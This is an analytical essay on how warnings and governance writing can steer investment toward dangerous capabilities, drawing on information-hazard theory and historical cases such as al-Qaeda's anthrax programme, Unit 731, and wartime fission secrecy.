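# When safety and governance writing steers investment toward the capabilities it warns about

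## How a warning can become a guide for investment

Risk writing is any analysis, list, measurement, forecast or rule proposal published to reduce the danger from a technology. Examples include a survey of how terrorists might spread disease, a test of what an AI system can do, an executive's essay on machines escaping control, and a draft law on which systems need a licence. To be taken seriously, the writers have to persuade readers that someone could build the technology and that it would be powerful, which is exactly what a person deciding whether to build it wants to know.

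The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, is an early example, though the evidence for it is thin. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that Western powers, by publicly condemning biological weapons, showed Japan that they considered such weapons useful, and so inspired the Japanese programme of the Second World War. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) traces the programme to Ishii Shiro, an army doctor, and reports only as hearsay that the signing of the Protocol first convinced him of the need for the weapons. Ishii also spent two years touring American and European research facilities before the army gave him a laboratory in 1932, and the tour alone could have convinced him.

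A steering effect occurs when a document that warns about a capability causes a reader to shift what they build or fund toward that capability. Buying vaccines in response to a warning is not a steering effect, since the author wanted readers to protect themselves. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had nobody published the document. Suppose that without the Geneva Protocol, Ishii would have got his laboratory in 1934, two years later than he did. The Protocol's impact would then be two extra years of work on the weapons rather than the whole programme.

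With AI, protection and capability are harder to tell apart because the same companies sell both. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) described how investors reacted after insiders at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was then expected to go public soon, aired fears that AI could destroy humanity. The warnings did not trouble many investors, and some saw a reason to buy, because companies and governments would have to spend money on AI to defend themselves if it is that dangerous. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers feared the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their own. These are opinions, and nobody in the article named an investment that a warning had led to.

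### Bostrom's typology and its limits

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards by what passes from sender to reader. The table applies five of his types to an invented case, a charity's report on drones that smuggle phones into prisons.

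| Hazard | Source of the risk | The prison drones |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The charity prints the hours when nobody watches the east wall. |
| Idea | A general idea, without the details | The charity remarks that a drone could clear a prison wall, and a smuggler works out the rest. |
| Attention | Emphasis on something already public | Trade magazines have covered the drones for years, but the charity ranks them first among forty smuggling methods. |
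| Template | A model to imitate | The charity describes how one gang divides the work among pilots, lookouts and sellers, and a second gang copies it. |
| Signalling | What the sender reveals about itself by communicating | Prison officials talk freely about every method except drones, and smugglers infer that the officials have no defence. |

Bostrom's list has a sixth entry, evocation, for vivid phrasing that stirs a reader whom dry prose would have left cold.

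People often use the term "information hazard" loosely. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept, stresses that a hazard is a risk, so a paper can be an information hazard even if no harm ever follows. The group prefers "potential information hazard" when nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm, and it advises against applying the label to all of biology. Calling a warning an information hazard is therefore a forecast, but claiming that it had a steering effect requires evidence of what some reader already did.

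Bostrom deliberately set false information aside, remarking that many of the ways it does harm are obvious. This omission matters for risk writing because readers spend money on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Writers usually cannot know whether a forecast is true when they publish it, so they cannot then apply a test that covers only true information. If the Protocol did persuade Ishii, for example, it persuaded him of something exaggerated. In February 1941 he reported to his superior that spreading disease deliberately was harder than he had once thought. In 1942 a campaign in Zhejiang killed more than 1,700 of Japan's own soldiers, and the army's general staff lost confidence in the weapons.

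A false lead is sometimes useful because an enemy wastes effort on it, but that effort can still kill people. Tsuneishi documents 850 people who had died in the programme's human experiments by 1943, well before anyone could call the weapons a success. A false warning also helps defenders less than a true one, since they prepare for a danger that is smaller than they think or absent.

Critics of technology can exaggerate what it does as easily as its sellers can. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw credits Lee Vinsel with the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts and exaggerates them further. Belshaw's example is the idea that Meta is developing a kind of mind-control ray for advertising. A critic who warns about such a tool is also describing a product that any advertiser would want.

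### Five routes from page to budget

A funder considering a project can weigh three numbers: *p*, the chance that it will work; *V*, the value of success; and *C*, the project's cost. The project is worth backing when *pV* is greater than *C*. A warning can influence a budget by five routes, which affect different parts of this calculation.

People work out whether a capability is worth pursuing only if it has their attention. An adversary looking for ways to do harm faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task", and a published ranking of a country's worst vulnerabilities shortens the search even when every entry is already public. Lewis and colleagues say, for example, that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's biological programme. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, which he considers a rather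 dull book and which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Evidence of feasibility raises *p*. If a project costs £10 million, would be worth £50 million and has a one-in-ten chance of success, its expected return is £5 million, and a sensible funder declines. If a document persuades the funder that the chance is four in ten, the expected return rises to £20 million, with no change in the technology. The starkest historical case is an event, the bombing of Hiroshima. When the American bomb project began in 1940, physicists elsewhere already knew the basic principles of fission, but nobody knew whether they would yield a practical weapon. Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote the official American account of the project, which the government released in August 1945. Seventeen years later, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, he wrote of the bombing, "This was the great disclosure,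 an atomic bomb could be made."

Smyth thought that published information and spying had probably mattered little compared with knowledge of the principles and the certainty that success was possible. He cited the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built very quickly even though the United States released no official information on it. But he had an interest in defending his own report, and he conceded that nobody could estimate how much other countries had owed to American publications. A written warning is also weaker proof than an explosion. How much it changes *p* depends on whether the author offers a demonstration, a measurement or only an argument.

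A target or metric mostly lowers *C*. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, publishes a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and such a measure is as useful to builders as to regulators. With an agreed measure, an engineer can compare two designs and drop the worse one early, a manager can set next year's goal, and an investor can rank companies that would otherwise be hard to compare. Bostrom's categories fit this route badly, because people can organise a great deal of work around a test score that contains no secret or new idea.

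Race framing presents a technology as a contest that one's own side could lose. This adds *L* to the funder's calculation, the loss it expects to avert by having the capability before a rival does, and the condition becomes *p*(*V* + *L*) > *C*. In the example above, with a one-in-ten chance of success, an *L* of £60 million raises the expected return from £5 million to £11 million, so the project goes ahead even though nobody is more confident that it will work. Race framing can have this effect even if the rival does not exist. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom judges that this fear was reasonable at the time but turned out to be unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later defended his decision to join but faulted himself for not reconsidering once it was clear that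 Germany had no bomb.

Some critics find the same appeal in the writing of AI companies. The New Republic's opinion article *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in January 2026. The article calls the essay "a pitch deck too" and argues that talk of China catching up makes the next funding round feel patriotic. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after the essay appeared. This timing doesn't show that the essay influenced investors, who may well have decided before it was published, since seventeen days is short for a deal of that size.

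A legal rule that burdens everything on one side of a threshold gives developers a reason to work just short of it, or to get the same result by a method the rule does not mention. If the rule counts the computation used to train a model, a developer can stop below the limit and spend the rest of the budget on improving the model afterwards. Lawmakers can leave obvious gaps. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty belonged to the laws of war and did not in itself stop a state from acquiring or stockpiling chemical and biological weapons. Zanders also credits the treaty with discrediting these weapons, which laid the foundations for complete bans decades later. The Japanese army broke the Protocol outright by using biological weapons on Chinese cities, so Japan is a poor example of designing around a rule.

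### Three groups of readers

The same text can influence one reader and not another, depending on what each was missing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The most capable would have found it anyway, and the least capable cannot use it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the author releases. A strong scientific insight helps experts who had just missed it, while working code helps people with much less skill. The paper is about technical research, but risk writing often supplies a motive instead of know-how, so motive should be counted among the things a reader may lack.

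Companies and investors usually already have the idea of building a capability, and the large ones have both money and skilled staff. They want a reason to put that project ahead of others, so they are influenced by evidence of feasibility, metrics and signs of future demand. A start-up may have the skill but need money from a fund that lacks the skill. If a warning impresses the fund, it may finance the start-up, even if the start-up learns nothing from the warning.

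States can find money and hire skilled people. They more often lack a motive, which a belief about a rival supplies, or confidence that a costly programme will work. Smyth held that after Hiroshima any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually make atomic bombs, given an enormous industrial effort. Censors could delay such a country by withholding details, but they could not make it lose interest.

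Small violent groups have a motive but usually lack money, equipment and, above all, skill, including tacit knowledge that people acquire through practice and cannot get from a page. Lewis and colleagues observe that even with perfect knowledge only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. They conclude that an author can share easily discovered facts widely if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because those readers have the facts already or soon will. Publishing even these facts can be dangerous when the likely misusers are many and unskilled, since most of them would never have found the facts themselves.

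A bare statement that something is possible and powerful matters most for investors and governments, while practical detail matters most for small groups. Removing the methods from a paper therefore makes it less useful to small groups but doesn't reduce its influence on investors and governments.

### The order of work

An author or reviewer can make the decision in five steps. Lewis and colleagues would start this work before the research begins, because once there are results, a public dispute over releasing them draws attention to what worries the author.

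1. Test the evidence. Name the readers who might build the capability, what each of them lacks and which route would supply it. If nobody can name such a reader, the fear is still only a potential hazard.
2. Price silence. Secrecy can slow the response to an emergency, and well-meaning people who have heard no warning can cause an accident. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as if it did not exist.
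3. Consult the record for that kind of document. Shevlane and Dafoe found AI researchers borrowing arguments for openness from computer security, where a company can often repair a flaw within weeks. When criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, for which no such repair exists.
4. Estimate the net effect, setting what builders and attackers would gain against what defenders would gain. Authors often say that somebody else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that argument out and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. A historian measuring counterfactual impact has to count the other publications; an author who does so hands every colleague the same excuse.
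5. Choose a form of release. The options run from full publication through partial or delayed versions to a private briefing. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies.

Someone has to be accountable for a decision to withhold something. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert. Its members would sign a public log entry and set a date to review the restriction, and anyone affected could contest it.

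## Judging whether a document changed what someone built

People who claim that a document led a reader to build a weapon often have little evidence beyond the fact that the document was published before the reader began work. Five tests help to judge such a claim.

1. The reader says so in a private record. People who want frightening weapons have reasons to talk about them in public, so a boast or a threat is poor evidence of their motives. A letter to a colleague or a request for money is better, although its writer may also be trying to win an argument.
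2. The decision follows the document closely. A gap of weeks means more than a gap of years, provided that the reader could have decided so fast. Anthropic's funding round, so soon after Amodei's essay, is doubtful for that reason.
3. Rival causes are weaker. The reader may have got the idea from an attack, a trip abroad or another publication. The historian has to ask what the reader would have done with all of those in place and only the document missing.
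4. The reader's plan matches what the document specifically said. Copied mistakes are the best evidence here. Two people can discover the same truth separately, but if an author understates the cost of a machine tenfold and a reader then budgets a tenth of what it needs, the reader probably took the figure from the author.
5. The investment produced a working capability. A reader can follow a warning into a dead end, so failure does not show that the warning had no influence. The test helps to measure how much harm the influence did.

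A reviewer can combine the evidence by asking how much more likely each finding would be if the document had mattered than if it had not. Suppose the odds that it mattered start at one to four. A decision within weeks might be twice as likely if the document mattered, which raises the odds to one to two, or a 33% chance. A copied mistake might be six times as likely, which raises them to three to one, or 75%. These numbers are guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if the findings are independent. But writing them down shows that the conclusion depends much more on the copied mistake than on the timing.

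### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

An unusually good private record survives from al-Qaeda. After the American-led attack on Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna describe the contents in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

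On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later bin Laden's successor, wrote to Atif about a book he had mostly finished reading. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He considered them as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. He thought finding a specialist would be quickest and cheapest, but he also wanted al-Qaeda to search on its own. He had drawn up a reading list from the book and asked Atif to find someone who could obtain the works on it. The list included articles from *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and the books *Tomorrow's Weapons*, *Chemical Warfare* and *Peace or Pestilence*. *Peace or Pestilence*, subtitled "Biological Warfare and How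 to Avoid It", was a warning published in 1949 by the bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury.

Atif and Zawahiri started their programme that May, under the code name "Yogurt" and with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The computer was bought from a dealer in stolen goods, so it is not ideal evidence. But searchers at an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar also found letters to Zawahiri about the programme, so there is little doubt that he was running it. A more serious limit is that he named no particular speech or report. He wrote of concerns the enemy had repeatedly expressed, which is evidence that many warnings together steered him, so one official's silence would probably have changed very little.

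The message also shows two kinds of influence. The public warnings were an attention hazard because they pointed al-Qaeda to weapons that armies had studied for most of a century. The book then saved Zawahiri some searching by giving him references.

Others have proposed different causes for al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Pita and Gunaratna contrast this with Zawahiri's message and suggest that the "enemy" he had in mind may have been William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. In Afghanistan, searchers allegedly found a photograph of this scene.

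Cohen's broadcast came eighteen months before the programme began and the Tokyo attack four years before, so the timing slightly favours the broadcast as the cause but does not settle the matter. The two explanations are also compatible, because Tenet was writing about weapons of mass destruction in general and Zawahiri about two kinds of them. Al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons may be older than either event. When it formalised its organisation in the early 1990s, it included a committee for them. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the same decade, several hundred times the budget of Yogurt. Most likely, al-Qaeda already wanted to kill on a large scale, and American warnings added germs to the methods it considered.

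The budget is the best evidence that al-Qaeda's plan matched the warnings. Officials had said that the weapons were simple to make, and al-Qaeda set aside about the price of a used car. Pita and Gunaratna explain that the weapons were in fact very hard to make, and that even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of specialists, ran into serious trouble and gave up some lines of research. Al-Qaeda's choice of anthrax, the agent in Cohen's example, is weaker evidence because anthrax was already the most familiar germ weapon.

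Milton Leitenberg, the biological weapons scholar whom Pita and Gunaratna cite for the link to Cohen, is more critical of the officials. He thinks they exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism and so drew the attention of the people they feared to the weapon. Zawahiri's message supports the claim that they drew attention to it, but an accurate warning with as much publicity would have done that too. Al-Qaeda would also have learned from an accurate warning that the work needed years, money and rare skills. That might have deterred Zawahiri, or it might have persuaded him to spend more and hire better people from the start. The false claim that the weapons were easy to make attracted him, but it may also have kept the programme small.

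Historians disagree about how far the programme got. Zawahiri's first recruit was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani state research council, who went to Europe to look for supplies. Rauf wrote back that he had obtained neither a disease-causing strain of anthrax nor the vaccines, and complained about the shortage of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree, who worked in Kandahar until the invasion drove him out. Malaysian police arrested him in December 2001.

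Harmouch writes instead that the two men "obtained anthrax strains" and that only the invasion stopped them. Rauf's letters are stronger evidence for the period when he was working, because he admitted to having made almost no progress even though he was asking his employer for more money and had good reason to report some. Sufaat may have done better later. Harmouch does not specify whether the strains could cause disease, which matters because Aum Shinrikyo, which was far richer than Yogurt, acquired only a harmless strain used to make vaccines. Al-Qaeda still had no weapon, but an American commission concluded in 2005 that it had got further than intelligence agencies had first estimated.

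Harmouch's article is also risk writing. She warns, perhaps rightly, that laboratory tools that once belonged to states are now cheap and widely available. Her warning is very close to the claim that Zawahiri noticed in the 1990s.

### Ishii Shiro and the Geneva Protocol

The story that the Geneva Protocol inspired Japan's biological weapons gets weaker as one traces it back. Barrett, in an article for the Warfare History Network, presents as fact that Ishii reasoned anything bad enough to outlaw must be effective. In 2018, Lewis and colleagues blamed Western condemnation more broadly. In 2005, Tsuneishi, a leading specialist on the programme, reported the story only as hearsay, with the words "it is said". He gives references for what Ishii told his superior in 1941 and for a prisoner's account of the 1942 campaign, but none for this story. He does not name anyone who heard it from Ishii,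 and these retellings can be traced no further back than his unnamed source.

The American historian Sheldon Harris gives a different date for Ishii's conversion. In *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, he writes that Ishii already believed germs were the weapon of the future by 1926, when he was finishing his doctorate. Harris does not mention the Protocol when he explains how the programme began.

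No private record supports the story, but few records of any kind survive from those years. The oldest official document Tsuneishi knows of about Unit 731, the main biological warfare unit, is a memorandum of April 1936, almost eleven years after the Protocol was signed. The Japanese authorities destroyed many of the unit's papers at the end of the war. A letter in which Ishii mentioned the ban could easily have been among them, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against the story.

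The dates partly support the story. If Harris is right about 1926, Ishii's foreign tour cannot have first convinced him, because he returned only in 1930. The Protocol, signed in June 1925, could have. But the army did not give him a laboratory until 1932, and a document that may explain what Ishii believed in 1926 is a poor explanation of what the army paid for six years later.

Other causes explain the funding much better. Harris portrays Ishii as an ultranationalist who hoped to advance his career through germ warfare and was very good at winning over powerful men, including a former surgeon general of the army and the war minister, Araki Sadao. Japan's seizure of Manchuria gave him a secluded place to experiment on prisoners, which he could not have hidden in Tokyo. The New World Encyclopedia's *Unit 731*, a weak source for a point like this, adds that in 1930 Ishii argued for a research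 unit because Western powers had programmes of their own. If so, he used the idea of an arms race to persuade his superiors, though his own reasons may have been different.

The Protocol contained almost nothing that a weapons designer could copy. Zanders describes a text of barely one page, mostly about gas, with a clause extending the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare" that was included only because Poland insisted. The text named no disease and gave no estimate of casualties. Any biological programme would match such a clause, so a match is not evidence that the Protocol influenced the programme. The same will be true of most short legal texts. Blaming one for a weapon requires a private record linking the two, or very close timing between them.

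If Ishii was following the subject closely enough to be struck by the Protocol, he could have been struck first by earlier, more frightening discussions at the League of Nations. In 1921 the British politician Lord Robert Cecil warned a League committee that new inventions made it possible to wipe out civilians on a large scale by dropping poison bombs from aircraft. He wanted scientists to publish their research on war gases in full because he believed nobody would use a weapon that every country understood. In 1924 a League commission reported on future chemical and bacteriological threats.

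Japan's conduct does not help decide the question. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government signed the Protocol on the first day but did not deposit its ratification until May 1970. The Protocol took effect for each signatory only on ratification, so Japan's germ attacks in China broke a rule that it had signed but not yet accepted as binding. The delay is consistent with a government keeping its options open or one that had lost interest.

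### Failure that still killed people

Ishii had far more money than al-Qaeda ever did. Harris puts annual spending on human biological warfare research at about $90 million in 1998 prices, and Tsuneishi counts 10,045 staff at the end of 1939. The results were poor by the army's own standards. In October 1940 heavy bombers made a risky low-altitude raid to spread plague in the city of Ningbo, and 106 people died. Tsuneishi calls this a military failure. Ishii made his admission to his superior four months later. By then Chinese officials had learned to recognise such attacks, and in 1941 they kept casualties in the city of Changde below ten.

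The attacks in Zhejiang in 1942 were much larger. A Japanese medic whom American forces captured in 1944 said that more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers fell ill, and 1,700 died, after their own army overran ground it had contaminated. He had seen the death statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing and believed the real number was higher, because the army habitually understated unpleasant figures. He is a single witness, but he was describing a disaster his own side had suffered and had no obvious reason to invent it.

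The work continued even after this. Ishii's unit had a new bomb by the end of 1944 and was preparing to use it when Japan surrendered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, 'Factories of Death' in WWII*, Harris concluded that Japan never produced a practical germ weapon of mass destruction.

The programme killed people throughout, many of them because the weapon did not yet work. Researchers experimented on prisoners to improve it, and Tsuneishi regards most of the attacks on Chinese cities as field trials. Tsuneishi documents 850 deaths up to July 1943, and specialists widely accept a figure of 3,000 for the main site by 1945. Dyson (2022), in *Unit 731 & the American Cover Up*, repeats an estimate of 140,000 to 226,000 deaths from the unit's weapons. The smaller figures cover deaths in custody, while the larger one includes deaths in epidemics, where nobody can reliably separate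 the victims of an attack from people who would have caught the disease anyway.

Al-Qaeda's failed anthrax effort, by contrast, caused no known deaths, partly because it spent little money and had little time. A state that follows an equally false lead can fund years of trials.

| Test | Al-Qaeda and American warnings | Ishii and the Geneva Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Private record | Yes, though Zawahiri named no single document | No, only hearsay |
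| Close timing | Partly: eighteen months after Cohen's broadcast | Partly: a year for Ishii's belief, seven for his laboratory |
| Weaker rival causes | Yes for choosing germs, no for wanting mass-casualty weapons | No |
| Plan matches document | Yes, including the mistaken belief that the work was easy | No, the text was too general |
| Working capability | No | No practical weapon of mass destruction, but many deaths |

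The claim about al-Qaeda is much better supported, but it concerns a few thousand dollars. Suppose a reviewer gives it a 90% chance of being true and gives the Ishii story 5%. Five per cent of a single year's Japanese spending is still $4.5 million, about a thousand times the top of al-Qaeda's budget. This justifies investigating weak stories about large programmes further, but not believing them. The $4.5 million overstates the Protocol's share, because the army would probably have paid for some of the work anyway.

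### Readers who leave no trace

Both cases came to light because somebody started with a weapons programme and looked back for its cause. This method cannot find readers whom a warning deterred, since a group that decides not to pursue anthrax does not open a laboratory or file a budget. Readers who were unaffected by the warning are just as hard to find.

Surviving records can make a warning look harmful even when it prevented more programmes than it caused. Imagine that a hundred violent groups hear an accurate warning about a weapon that is powerful but very hard to make. Four start a programme because of it, ten decide against one they would otherwise have started, and eighty-six carry on as before. If the police later seize the files of half the groups that started, a historian will find two cases of steering and none of deterrence, although the warning reduced the number of programmes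 by six.

Refusals are occasionally recorded. After Sufaat fled Afghanistan, he asked a scientist at an Indonesian institute to help restart the anthrax work, and the scientist refused. Pita and Gunaratna learned this from intelligence officers who helped interrogate Sufaat and an associate. If the two men had stayed free, nobody outside their circle would have heard about the refusal.

Some steering also never becomes public. Zawahiri's message did because al-Qaeda lost its refuge and a thief sold a computer to a journalist. American investigators questioned Ishii's researchers because Japan had lost a war. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. If a company raised its budget after reading a warning, its board papers would record the decision, but outsiders would be unlikely to see them. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from defeated organisations, which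 may make failure look more typical of steered programmes than it is.

Historians can reduce the bias by starting with the documents. For the Geneva Protocol, they would take all forty-four delegations at the conference and find out which governments began work on germ weapons afterwards, which already had a programme and which dropped the idea. This would miss anything a government had hidden, but it would include governments that did nothing. An author who has not yet published can do better by asking a sample of likely readers what they intend to fund, then asking them again a few months after the warning appears. A second group that had not read the warning would show how much plans would have changed anyway.

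## Counting the cost of staying silent

An author who fears that a document will steer someone toward a weapon can decide not to publish it, but silence has drawbacks too. Physicists working on nuclear fission withheld their work between 1939 and 1945, and their letters, telegrams and memoirs show much of what they gained and lost by doing so. Most of what they withheld was research rather than writing about risks, so the episode is better evidence about keeping research secret than about withholding warnings.

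Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, when a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough neutrons to cause more than one further split, a chain reaction grows. In 1939 this meant uranium might one day fuel a power station or destroy a city.

### How physicists came to censor themselves

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the version he then imagined, and they found secrecy alien to science.

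Szilárd tried again when news of fission reached New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilárd by assuming the danger was real and preparing for it. On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission and that he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

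The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. The number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished, and Columbia's estimate of about two made a chain reaction look barely possible. At the end of March Szilárd's friends telegraphed a plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

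Joliot refused. His group believed in open science and wanted to be first, partly to win money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of Columbia, and they thought the manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the same discovery. Above all, they assumed that physicists everywhere were working hard on the question. In fact, only the Columbia group, which had agreed to wait, was doing a similar experiment.

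On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Two German scientists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, then wrote to the War Office in Berlin that the latest nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive vastly more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, one week after the paper, and says a War Office project followed immediately.

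This is much stronger evidence of influence than the story about Ishii and the Geneva Protocol, because the timing is close and the letter survives. It still doesn't prove that Germany would have stayed idle without Joliot. Once fission was public, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. German physicists could have had the same thought and counted the neutrons themselves. Joliot probably brought the German project forward by some months rather than creating it.

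After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilárd had helped get Einstein's letter about uranium to President Roosevelt, which led to the creation of a government committee. He asked the committee to organise secrecy and to pay young physicists something for the papers they withheld. The committee did nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

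Szilárd had already withheld his own paper on reactors. He asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. In May Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report by two Berkeley physicists who had made plutonium's immediate precursor, neptunium. They had not seen its connection to fission.

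Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, with no government involvement. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates.

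### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's anniversary profile, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, describes how he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet work resume, warning that once the West had the weapon, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the research.

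Flerov had a personal reason to look for such articles. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had announced in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books writes that the paper passed without comment, and attributes this to deliberate caution. Most papers get little response, so one unanswered paper is weak evidence of a secret project, but the disappearance of a whole subject from several countries' journals is much stronger evidence.

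It is much less clear that the letter changed Soviet policy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it. Moscow also had much stronger evidence from its spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. By early 1942 several agents had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on one.

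Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) trace the official decision in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. In autumn 1942 the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, prepared a paper for Stalin from intelligence reports, and on 28 September the State Defence Committee ordered research to resume. In February 1943 it put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. These historians work at the institute Kurchatov founded, so they have reason to credit its scientists, but they too describe the scientists' opinions as "supported by intelligence". Scientific Russia dates Flerov's recall from the front to 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

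The spies' reports would probably have been enough without Flerov, but his letter may have helped to make them credible. Soviet officials worried that the West was feeding their agents false information, and Flerov had reached the same conclusion as the spies from the contents of a library. According to an archivist's summary of a 1944 letter from Kurchatov to Beria, intelligence reports and his own scientists had both prodded Stalin into starting a small programme.

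Open publication had prompted a similar appeal a year earlier. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the government to organise military work on atomic energy, citing recent papers, most of them published abroad. Flerov's argument relied instead on the fact that foreign journals had stopped publishing such work. Competent Soviet physicists would have had the idea whether or not foreign journals kept publishing.

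Nobody has shown whether German scientists noticed the same gap. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), a post on historian Alex Wellerstein's nuclear secrecy blog, Restricted Data, reports finding almost nothing published on what the Axis powers knew.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released Smyth's official account of how it had made the bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) mentions a copy that cost thirty-five cents. Smyth wrote that the people "must be informed if they are to discharge their responsibilities wisely". General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the report to mark the limit of what scientists could say without risking prosecution, because thousands of them were about to go home and talk.

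The government did not think publication was safe. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) quotes the official deciding on the release, who called a carefully prepared statement "the lesser evil" because it might "take the stage away from the others". Groves allowed the report to include anything that a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years. He therefore let Smyth describe which methods had worked and roughly how, but kept back details such as the design of the plutonium bomb. Critics at the time argued that the general picture was the more important secret, because anyone guided by it would discover the details along the way.

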